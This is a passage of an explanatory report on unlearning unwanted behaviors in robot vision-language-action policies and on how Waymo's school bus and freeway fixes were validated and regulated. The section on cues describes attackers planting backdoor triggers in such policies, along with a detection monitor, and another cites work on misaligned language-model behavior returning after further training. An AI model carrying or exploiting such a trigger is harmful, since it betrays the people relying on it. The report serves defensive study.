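where a, b and c set the weight of each term. L_retain is small if the edited model still predicts the recorded actions in the retain set and its outputs stay close to the original model's. L_feature measures how much the internal activity of the vision encoder and connector has changed on the retain and boundary sets. L_forget is the model's error in predicting the actions in the forget set, and L_mismatch is the difference between the edited and original models' outputs there. Because of the minus signs, training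 increases these last two.

The method edits the vision encoder first, then the connector, then the upper layers of the language model. At each stage, it picks layers that strongly affect the forget set and that should do little harm to the retain set when changed. If the behavior persists, it edits more layers of the language model.

The simplest alternative, *gradient ascent*, only increases L_forget, which makes the old movement less likely but does not specify a better one. A robot that flails or freezes therefore also counts as having forgotten.

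### Which scores come from rollouts?

Ranjan and Polyzou report six scores. These are the results for OpenVLA on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings:

| Score | Source | Gradient ascent | VLA-Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the forget set (higher is better) | Recorded data | 93 | 93 |
| Retained performance (higher is better) | Recorded data | 60 | 91 |
| Drop in action accuracy, forget set (higher is better) | Recorded data | 0.89 | 0.88 |
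| Drop in action accuracy, retain set (lower is better) | Recorded data | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Task success | Rollouts, by definition | 40% | 78% |
| Safety violations | Rollouts, by definition | 5% | 5% |

VLA-Forget and gradient ascent score almost the same on forgetting and have the same violation rate, but the model edited by gradient ascent completes only about half as many tasks. This difference could clearly be predicted from the open-loop scores on the retain set. Those scores also show that VLA-Forget lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points on actions it was supposed to preserve.

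The last two rows need some caution. Ranjan and Polyzou define both scores over rollouts, but they do not say which simulator or robot they used or how many episodes they ran. Open X-Embodiment contains only recordings, so it cannot supply rollouts by itself. The results also lack a row for the unedited model, which would serve as a positive control. Without it, readers cannot tell how much the edit reduced violations, since a rate of 5% would be a large improvement on 60% but almost none on 6%.

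The researchers say that their method does not guarantee erasure and that their tests may miss failures in longer tasks, compounding errors and unusual cases on real robots. They also leave open whether the method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses the behavior.

### A robot that cannot act also stops misbehaving

Suppose a robot completes every knife handover but offers the blade first half the time. An edit that makes it drop the knife in 90% of runs, and changes nothing else, cuts blade-first handovers from 50% of runs to 5%. The robot still offers the blade first in half of the handovers it completes. In the other runs, it drops the knife before offering either end, so those runs hardly count as encounters.

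*Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates: how often the robot completes the task at all, and how often it does so in an acceptable way. Its editing method, MoRE, trains a temporary program to predict from the policy's internal activity how the robot will do the task. MoRE then adjusts the policy until the program predicts an acceptable way. It does this only where the robot does not yet seem committed to one way of doing the task, and it uses a retain loss to protect the acceptable behavior.

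In one simulated task, a four-legged robot could take either of two routes, and the researchers edited it to use only one. They also tried each part of the training alone. Subtracting one of their rates from the other gives the share of trips by the unwanted route:

| Version | Completed, wanted route | Completed, unwanted route | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Retain loss only | 49% | 51% | 0% |
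| Redirection only | 27% | 26% | 47% |
| Both | 84.3% | 0.4% | 15.3% |

With redirection alone, the robot still took the unwanted route in about half of the trips it completed. The unwanted behavior appeared to fall by almost half only because the robot had become worse at walking to the goal. With both parts, its choice of route did change. Even then, some of the 15.3% of trips that failed may have started along the unwanted route, and neither rate would show it. For a dangerous behavior, testers should score those attempts too.

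Ranjan and Polyzou made the edit stronger by raising the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Between the lowest and highest settings, violations fell from 11% to 3%, but task success also fell, from 80% to 62%. A maker that chose a version by its violation rate alone would pick the one with the lowest task success.

### Acting on a grasp that never happened

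Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to remove a behavior that can be recognized only over a whole rollout. A robot arm closes its gripper on empty air, moves to the destination and opens the gripper there, as if it had been holding the object. The researchers call this *state hallucination* and count it separately for grasping, transport and placing. In simulation, they detect it from the exact positions of the robot and the object.

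The SOUL method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the policy's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers compared runs that failed with a hallucination, runs that failed without one, and clean successes. They picked the five features most closely tied to hallucination and the five most closely tied to success, each in a particular region of the image, such as the gripper. Training then weakened the hallucination features and strengthened the success features.

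The researchers ran the original policy, a version edited by gradient ascent and the SOUL version in two simulators:

| | OpenVLA: original | Gradient ascent | SOUL | π0.5: original | Gradient ascent | SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any hallucination | 70% | 84% | 44% | 40% | 60% | 22.9% |
| Runs with a placing hallucination | 16% | 0% | 6% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Task success | 26% | 0% | 58% | 41.9% | 4.8% | 54.3% |

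SOUL substantially reduced hallucinations and made the robots better at their tasks, but one model still hallucinated in more than a fifth of runs and the other in more than two-fifths. In 50 rollouts on real robot arms across both models, successes without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points and failures with hallucination fell by 22.

Gradient ascent made hallucination more common overall but eliminated placing hallucinations, probably because the robot rarely reached the destination. A tester who defined the target behavior as "opens an empty gripper at the destination" would have judged gradient ascent a complete success and SOUL only a partial success for OpenVLA.

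Lee and colleagues also compared individual outcomes before and after the edit. On average, 89% of the original task successes and hallucination-free steps were preserved. About one in nine got worse, but these losses don't show in the overall success rate, which rose.

### Real trials with two reference policies

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful real-robot test, in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They collected 130 demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup to a target. In 30 of them, the demonstrator released the cup in the wrong place and knocked over the target object. They trained policies on all 130 demonstrations, then tried to remove the effect of those 30.

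Each version attempted the task from the same 20 starting positions of the cup. People scored shuffled video clips without knowing which version they were watching. The policy trained on all 130 demonstrations served as a positive control, and one retrained on only the 100 good demonstrations showed what a successful removal should look like. ACT is a smaller policy trained from scratch:

| Version | ACT: successes in 20 trials | π0.5: successes in 20 trials |
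|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 |
| Briefly trained further on the 100 good ones | 9 | 18 |
| Redirected toward good actions | 18 | 17 |
| Retrained on the 100 good ones | 20 | 19 |

The redirecting edit belongs to the same family as MoRE. After this edit, the knocking did not occur in these trials, and the few remaining failures were of other kinds, such as dropping the cup short of the target. But 20 trials per policy are too few to show that the knocking is rare. The researchers also tested the versions one after another instead of mixing them, so a gradual change in the equipment could have affected the comparison.

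The harmful behavior depended on where the cup started. In the positive control, the unedited π0.5 avoided it at two of the 20 starting positions, so a tester who used only those two might have seen no problem even before the edit.

Open-loop scores were misleading for some of the edits. Further training on the good demonstrations moved π0.5's actions on recorded scenes only 4.6% of the way toward the retrained policy's, but raised its real-world successes from 2 to 18. In a separate simulated comparison of 14 methods, EU-k came closest to the retrained policy on a test for traces of the removed demonstrations, but the policy it produced could no longer do the task.

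That test, a *membership test*, checks whether a policy fits the removed demonstrations better than similar ones it never saw. A score of 0.5 means the tester cannot tell the two groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The retrained ACT policies averaged 0.639. The redirected policy scored 1.000, the same as before the edit, even though it now succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The edit had changed the movements around the harmful release but left the policy's memory of the rest of those demonstrations largely intact. This is a good reason to test again whenever the model changes, although it does not show that the behavior will return.

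### Return after compression or more training

Makers often store each of a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a robot's onboard computer. This compression can undo a small edit. If an edit changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression rounds weights to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5.

Ranjan and Polyzou measured violations again after compressing their edited OpenVLA models:

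| Method | Before compression | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5% | 12% | 16% |
| VLA-Forget | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Two edits that looked equally safe before compression differed by a factor of two afterward, so a maker has to test the compressed version that will run on the robot. These results do not include task success, so we cannot tell whether compression also made the robots less capable. For another method, SalUn, violations fell from 12% to 10% after compression to 4 bits, which could mean that the behavior became rarer or that the robot did less.

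More training can also bring a behavior back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a test for this in language models. After suppressing a behavior, the researchers train the model further, either on the kind of data that first caused the behavior or on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning. In the second case, they check for the behavior repeatedly during training. They also measure general ability. A robot maker could similarly teach an edited policy a new household task and check several times during training whether the removed behavior has returned. Lee and colleagues did their real-robot fine-tuning before unlearning, so their results do not show whether later training would bring the behavior back.

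Old data can keep a behavior alive even while new training opposes it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated a delivery robot that several scripted users corrected in turn. One user had taught it to prefer a particular gap in a wall. After that user left, the others all steered it toward the other gap. The researchers compared the robot with one that had never met the departed user and measured how much more often it chose that user's gap:

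| Rounds of training after the user left | Old corrections kept | Old corrections deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 points | 66 points |
| 2 | 18 points | 2 points |
| 4 | 12 points | 0 points |
| 8 | 10 points | 1 point |

The habit persisted because the training program kept reusing the departed user's corrections from its stored past data. Deleting those corrections removed nearly all of the habit.

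Deleting a departed user's data is not enough if users only nudge the robot instead of taking full control. If a nudge moves the robot 30% of the way toward what the user wants, the recorded correction is still 70% the robot's own action, which may contain the habit. Other people's corrections can then pass on the departed user's influence, and no method that Pathak and Krishna tried fully removed it. A maker that deletes every recording of an incident may therefore still have later recordings in which the faulty policy shaped the robot's actions.

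### Behaviors that wait for a cue

Some behaviors appear only when a particular cue is present, such as an object or a word in the instruction. *TMT* (2026) examines vision-language-action models in which an attacker has planted such a cue during training. The robots do their tasks normally without the cue, but when it was present, the success rates of three affected policies were 0%, 0.4% and 0%.

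The researchers then trained each policy to act in a scene with the cue as it had acted in the same scene without it. Success with the cue rose to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. But this training requires such pairs of scenes, so engineers must already know what the cue is. The researchers also built a monitor that detects unusual activity inside the network without requiring engineers to know the cue. On unfamiliar tasks, it detected 73.6% to 100% of runs with a cue, depending on the type of attack.

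A cue can also arise by accident. If everyone who demonstrated blade-first handovers happened to work under a red lamp, a policy could learn to offer the blade only in red light. The original policy and the edited one would then both look safe in a test set recorded in daylight, no matter how many scenes it included.

Even tests that sample real conditions can easily miss a rare cue. If a cue that always triggers the behavior appears in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, a robot has about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without meeting it. The maker could then correctly claim a recurrence rate below 1 in 1,000, even though the behavior would still occur every time the cue appeared.

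A positive control would show that a test lacks the cue. To identify the cue, the maker can look for something the original incidents had in common, or run a scene search that varies the color of the light as well as the objects and wording.

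## What did real roads show after Waymo's school bus fix?

Real roads contain cues that nobody thought to put in a test set or simulator, so a maker needs evidence from real vehicles before it can claim that a behavior is rare. The ways of collecting this evidence differ mainly in who controls the car and how many people they put at risk.

| Trial | Who drives | What testers learn about school buses | Main weakness |
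|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed track** | The fixed policy | Whether the car waits in chosen situations, repeated as often as they like | Staff can stage only what they think of |
| **Staged road encounter** | The fixed policy, often with a safety driver | Whether the car waits for a real bus in real traffic | Few encounters, and the safety driver may step in |
| **Shadow mode** | A person or the current software | When the fixed policy would first have driven off | The fixed policy's outputs have no effect |
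| **Gradual release** | The fixed policy, in part of the fleet | Whether the behavior recurs in ordinary service | A small group of cars may meet too few buses |
| **Fleet monitoring** | The fixed policy, in every car | How often the behavior recurs across the fleet | Recurrences that nobody detects don't count |

*Shadow mode* is an open-loop test on real roads. The new software runs inside a car that a person or the current software is driving, and engineers record what it would have done. This can catch a policy that would leave too early, at no extra risk. It can't show what the policy would do after the car creeps forward or a remote assistant responds.

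*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo's step-by-step expansion, which includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. For the school bus fix, the public record shows a gradual release, fleet monitoring and one staged test.

### From the first violation to the hotfix

Waymo installed its August 20 release on most of its cars in mid-September 2025. The first violation it later traced to the fault came on September 22. Nobody cited the car, and Waymo found the violation through its own monitoring, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA on December 10.

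On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report about the incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week and says similar incidents had likely already happened.

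Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. On October 30 the company decided to send a *hotfix*, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The recall report states that validation was successful but does not describe it. Waymo then installed the hotfix on all 3,067 affected cars in stages between November 5 and 17.

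A gradual release that short could hardly have shown whether the hotfix worked. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, dated from September 25 to November 14, or about one every four days across the fleet. If the first stage covered a tenth of the cars for four days and the hotfix did nothing, the expected number of citations would have been only 0.1, with about a 91% chance of none. Waymo's own monitoring also catches violations that don't lead to citations. But even with ten violations for every citation, there would still have been a 38% chance of seeing no violations in the first stage if the hotfix did nothing.

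### Why still images could miss the fault

Waymo has not published the tests that the August release passed, so any explanation of why those tests missed the fault is inferred from how the fault worked.

A test on still images might check whether the software recognizes a school bus, detects the stop arm and chooses to stop. The faulty software could pass it, because the affected cars did stop or begin to stop. They drove on later because the software made a mistaken prediction about other road users and so treated the cars as being in the way. Software normally bases such a prediction on several moments of movement, which one image doesn't contain.

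The car's own stop was also part of the cause, because the software makes the mistaken decision only while the car is yielding. Images recorded during the approach to a bus therefore cannot trigger it. Images recorded during the wait might, but probably few would. If the mistaken decision lasts half a second of a 40-second wait, an image picked at random from that wait has about a 1% chance of coming from that half second.

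Replaying whole waits through the complete new software would have had a better chance of exposing the mistaken prediction, if the recordings included vehicles whose movements prompted it. A closed-loop simulation would have needed such vehicles too. If every simulated bus stood still until it had finished loading, the software might never have concluded that the car was in the bus's way.

### Austin after the hotfix

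Waymo told the Austin school district on November 5 that software updates were in place. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's lawyer replied on November 20 that five more violations had occurred since November 5. The last cars did not receive the hotfix until November 17, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have it. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

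Four days after the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a suitable fix and planned a recall. Her email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cited 19 documented violations in Austin. Waymo announced the recall on December 5. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service. The recall involved no further software update because every affected car already had the hotfix.

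The district then helped Waymo test the software. In early December it provided a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transportation director told Ekbatani that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" after the test.

Ekbatani gives no results for the test, but even a perfect result would have been compatible with those violations. If each encounter took five minutes, the two cars could have completed 96 encounters. A car that illegally passes 1 in 100 buses would get through all 96 without a violation about 38% of the time, and one that illegally passes 1 in 1,000 would do so about 91% of the time. Using buses from different manufacturers was a good check of whether the software recognized them all. But a parking lot lacks oncoming lanes and impatient commuters, and the fault had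 depended on how the software predicted other road users' movements.

The later violations varied. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, describes one on December 19, when a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. The transportation director said that some cars had not stopped at all before reaching the bus. A hotfix for cars that stop and then leave too early would not necessarily help with cars that never stop.

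### The wrong answer on January 12

The best-documented violation happened on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear weather on a dry road. A remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from the waiting Waymo about the bus. Four ordinary cars had passed the bus before the answer came. The Waymo then passed it too, and the car behind followed. According to NTSB, six vehicles passed the bus and there was no crash.

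The hotfix could have worked as intended without preventing this violation, because the car stayed stopped until a person gave it wrong information.

Almost six weeks earlier, on December 3, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the software or an assistant could decide to proceed past a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

Waymo could stop assistants from releasing a car while the car's sensors detect an extended stop arm. That would keep some wrong answers from taking effect, but it might also strand a car behind a broken-down bus whose arm was stuck out. It would not help if the sensors failed to recognize the arm, and the car's question suggests that the software was unsure about the bus or its signals.

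### Most of the counted incidents came after the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) quotes the regulator's document. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents" (the total is confidential), and "a majority" of them happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix.

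Austin documented several illegal passes of school buses after every affected car had the hotfix. A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed.

The published counts are hard to compare because they cover different things:

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the fault, September 25 to November 14, 2025 |
| 19 | Violations in Austin, as of the district's letter in November 2025 |
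| 24 | Violations in Austin, as of mid-January 2026, according to Ekbatani (Blad gives 23) |
| 9 | Violations in Atlanta from May 2025 to January 2026 |
| 8 | Citations from the Austin district in NHTSA's summary for the query |

Atlanta's count begins three months before the software release that introduced the fault, so it may include violations with other causes. The query's summary lists citations, while the districts counted every violation they documented. NHTSA's definition is also broader than Waymo's. Its December request covered any pass while a bus was preparing to load, loading or finishing, even if the car never slowed down.

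The Austin figures alone do not show that most violations came after the fix. Of the 24 violations, 14 happened before November 5, so at most 10 could have come after November 17. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents from other places, from later months or from Waymo's own records. It had asked Waymo for internal field reports as well as complaints and citations.

Even if a clear majority of the incidents happened after the fix, we can't tell from that alone how much the rate changed. In an invented example, NHTSA has counted 36 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to November 17, or four a week, and slightly more after the fix. If the later incidents were spread over the roughly 36 school weeks before the query opened, the rate fell by three quarters, to about one a week. If they all happened in the first 12 of those weeks, before March, the rate in that period was still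 about three a week, and the hotfix accomplished much less.

The number of incidents also depends on how often the cars encountered stopped school buses. Waymo's fleet grew during this time, so a constant number of incidents per week would mean fewer incidents per car. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but no such figure appears in the public accounts of the query.

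### No collisions and no citations since March

*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report on the query, describes an earlier case in Austin in which a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo emphasizes that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries, but apparently no school bus was involved.

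The lack of collisions is only somewhat reassuring about harm. If the 23 violations in Blad's count are independent, having no collisions among them is still consistent with a collision in up to about 12% of illegal passes. It also doesn't show whether the cars have stopped passing buses illegally, since a car can do that without hitting anybody.

More relevantly, Waymo said after the query opened that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, specifies that this refers to school bus citations.

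If that is accurate, the behavior has probably become much rarer in Austin. The district recorded about five violations between November 20 and mid-January, or roughly one per school week, excluding holidays. At that rate, Waymo would have committed about 20 more violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the opening of the query. Even if only a third of them had led to citations, the chance of receiving none would be about 0.1%. This assumes that Waymo drove near Austin's buses as much as before and that the cameras and police were as active.

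The improvement also came months after the November hotfix, so later changes may account for much of it. Waymo may have improved the software or its instructions to remote assistants, but it did not specify in its statement what it changed.

How rare the behavior has become across the country is much less certain. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000 a week, the cars had about 60,000 encounters in those 20 weeks. The rule of three then gives different upper limits under different assumptions:

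| Assumption | Upper limit on the recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| Every encounter is with a stopped bus, and every violation leads to a citation | 1 in 20,000 |
| Only one violation in ten leads to a citation | 1 in 2,000 |
| In addition, only one encounter in ten is with a stopped bus | 1 in 200 |

The second assumption matters because districts differ in how well they detect violations. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since the program began in 2024, and some of them record cars that pass an extended stop arm. In a district without such cameras, a violation may go unrecorded unless the bus driver or a bystander reports it. The Los Angeles school district told Blad it had no documented incidents, which could mean its buses had no trouble with Waymo's cars or that nobody recorded any.

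### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo dealt with another recurring behavior partly by taking its cars off the roads where it occurred. This sequence for the first half of 2026 comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and the version that Waymo amended in July:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
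| After April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its awareness of closures and its response to them |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 | Waymo begins to install a software remedy |
| June 17 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,871 vehicles |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume |
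| June 29 | All driverless vehicles have the remedy |

As with the school buses, the same outcome had more than one cause. The Phoenix cars failed to recognize closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo's changes after April addressed closures planned in advance and didn't prevent the May events.

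The June remedy was broader. According to the amended NHTSA filing, it improved the software's recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be in one, and it gave remote assistants more ways to help. The last two changes make a recurrence less dangerous but no less likely, which is sensible when a maker can't be sure the behavior is gone.

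California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways effective November 11, 2026, less than five months after freeway driving resumed. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the company's corrective actions, and its examples included three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Paoletto also describes a car that tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

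Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. Its cars had been using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On November 20, Waymo announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They involved 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) reports that vehicles entered such lanes 11 times and that there was no final remedy. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries connected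 with this problem, according to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents.

The other recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. As with the school buses, the cars stopped correctly but left before they had permission. The causes may be unrelated, but a maker that finds one such failure has good reason to test every other situation where a car must wait for permission to move.

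### Withdrawal instead of a proven fix

A software fix tries to change v(x), the policy's result in each course of events, in the earlier formula for the failure probability, Σ p(x) · v(x). Withdrawing from freeways makes p(x) zero for every course of events on a freeway. As long as the cars stay off freeways, which is easy to check, Waymo doesn't have to prove anything about how its software handles cones.

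But withdrawing from freeways does not remove the behavior from the policy, so a clean record during the withdrawal is not evidence of a fix. Withdrawal also stops real freeway encounters. Waymo has to rely on simulation, closed tracks and test drives before returning, then expand gradually while watching for recurrences.

Austin demanded a similar partial withdrawal in November 2025. Keeping the cars off the roads for eight hours and ten minutes each school day would have prevented most encounters with loading buses, though not those around midday. When Waymo declined, its hotfix had been in every car for less than three weeks, which was too short a time to support a strong claim about a rare behavior.

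The best argument for Waymo's decision is that people who cannot get a robotaxi may ride with a human driver, and human drivers pass school buses too. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or roughly 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars committed 24 violations in about that time, or about 0.7% of the total. If they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, they broke the law less often than the average driver, and replacing them with ordinary cars could have led to more illegal passes. If their share was smaller, withdrawing them would probably have reduced the number. The district's figures do not include Waymo's share of those vehicles, so they do not show which is true.

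## What evidence do vehicle regulators accept?

Waymo installed its school bus hotfix without asking a federal regulator to approve it first, because US vehicle makers certify their own products. In the European Union, a maker must first obtain *type-approval*, in which a government authority certifies that a type of vehicle or system meets the legal requirements (European Union, 2024). New UN rules for automated driving are meant to work under both arrangements.

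| | UN Regulation 185 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Not yet in force | In force | In force |
| **Can simulation alone support approval?** | No | No | There is no approval, and no general rule on what evidence a fix needs |
| **How must the maker validate its simulator?** | It must show that the simulator is credible for the tests it supports | It must document the simulator's accuracy, limits and uncertainty | No general requirement |
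| **What must it show again after a software update?** | Whatever the authority asks for, if the update affects the approval | The same | Nothing in advance |

### The UN's five kinds of evidence

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, approved two texts on automated driving systems in June 2026. Regulation 185 is for countries that use type-approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 covers the same subject for countries that don't, including the United States. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's evidence under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor reviews it under Global Technical Regulation 26.

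Regulation 185 will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) sent them formal notice on July 30, giving them six months to do so. UN News (2026) had reported that the rules would probably enter into force sooner, in about a month.

Under the new rules, an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human. *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport directorate (DGITM), lists the five kinds of evidence that the UN approach combines: simulation, track tests, open-road tests, an audit and monitoring in operation. The audit examines both the car and the company, including how the company's engineers track failures and decide that a fix is ready.

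Session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, describe rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring and *safety case* (a structured argument that the car is safe enough) than on strict pass/fail tests.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, quotes the regulation's main paragraphs on testing. An assessor checks whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the safety case, and the manufacturer must explain the methods, measures and targets it used for coverage. The quoted paragraph counts real-world results toward coverage, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence.

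Because the maker proposes the measure of coverage, an assessor needs to examine it closely. If the maker's list of situations has one entry for "stopped school bus", a single five-second wait could count as covering it. A list with a separate entry for each combination of waiting time, lighting and following traffic would be much harder to cover.

Approval as a whole can't depend on simulation alone, but the check of a single claim might. Assessors also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which these tests could be virtual, as long as they stay within what the simulator can handle (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance was still a draft in the autumn, with a vote expected in March.

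### How a maker shows the EU that its simulator is credible

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets detailed EU rules for fully automated vehicles that drive within a set area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. Under the original scheme, makers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit in March 2026 with self-parking cars, which may go no faster than 30 km/h.

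Approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Where relevant, these tests include road works marked with cones and stops ordered by traffic officers, the kinds of situation that led to Waymo's two recalls of November 2026. The set has no test for school buses, but cars must obey the traffic rules of the country they drive in. Manufacturers must also write scenarios for foreseeable critical situations that the set leaves out.

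Road tests alone could not support approval either. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years to cover that.

Simulation therefore has to carry much of the argument, and the maker must justify its use in a "simulation handbook". For a school bus simulator, the work would go roughly like this:

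1. State what the simulator is for, what it leaves out and how accurate it has to be.
2. Record where the real data behind it came from and how good they are.
3. Check the code for faults and estimate the size of rounding and other numerical errors.
4. Vary the simulator's settings to find those that change the results most, such as the amount of dirt on the stop arm.
5. Compare simulated and real runs, using measures and limits chosen for the purpose.
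6. Estimate the uncertainty that remains and add a safety margin to allow for it.

If a simulator has random elements, the maker must report how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. The authority reviews the handbook and can check it with physical tests.

The regulation gives no figure for the limit in step 5, so the maker sets it and has to justify it. The regulation also doesn't explicitly require a positive control. A simulator could reproduce a car's position and speed almost perfectly as it approaches a bus but never produce the mistaken prediction that makes the car leave. An authority could check for this by asking to see how the unfixed version performs in the simulator.

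The rules are stronger on remote assistance. A remote operator may confirm a maneuver that a stationary car proposes, which is close to what happened in Austin. The maker's safety analysis has to cover the operator's mistakes and misunderstandings, and the car must record each request and reply. A maker that followed these rules carefully would have had to consider, before its cars carried passengers, that an operator might give a wrong answer about a school bus.

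### After an update in Europe

For software updates, the EU regulation relies on UN Regulation 156, under which a maker must work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker applies to extend the approval, and the authority decides what further evidence it needs. The EU regulation does not list tests to repeat after each release.

The manufacturer judges first and can easily be wrong. Engineers might reasonably have expected the new predictions in Waymo's August 2025 release not to affect how the car behaves at school buses, in which case they would have had no reason to test that behavior again.

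A maker may also reuse earlier results about its simulator's credibility, but a fix can put the car in situations those results did not cover, such as the later part of a long wait.

Once the cars are on the road, the maker must report to the authority every year and explain how it has dealt with any significant new safety problem. If the maker changes the system to correct a newly identified problem that poses an unreasonable risk, it must report the change within a month. The car's record of each event must also include the software version, so investigators can separate incidents before a fix from those after it.

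The yearly figures may still be too coarse for a rare behavior. Makers normally report events per hour or per kilometer, but judging a school bus fix requires a rate per encounter. An illegal pass that hurts nobody and damages nothing also falls outside the regulation's definition of a critical occurrence, which requires a collision.

### Review after release in the United States

Under a 1966 law, US automakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve new models or software updates in advance. Most of the standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and none includes a test of whether a car waits for a school bus.

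A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles for free. It does not have to prove to NHTSA beforehand that the repair works, and it may rely on simulation alone. One sentence in Waymo's recall report, stating that validation had succeeded, was enough. NHTSA can demand records later and open a recall query if incidents continue, as it did with Waymo almost a year after the hotfix. States can add their own conditions, such as California's freeway ban.

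This system lets a maker act quickly. Waymo began installing the hotfix six days after deciding on it. A long approval process would have left the faulty software on the road unless Waymo stopped driving the cars. But the public may discover that a fix doesn't work before the regulator does.

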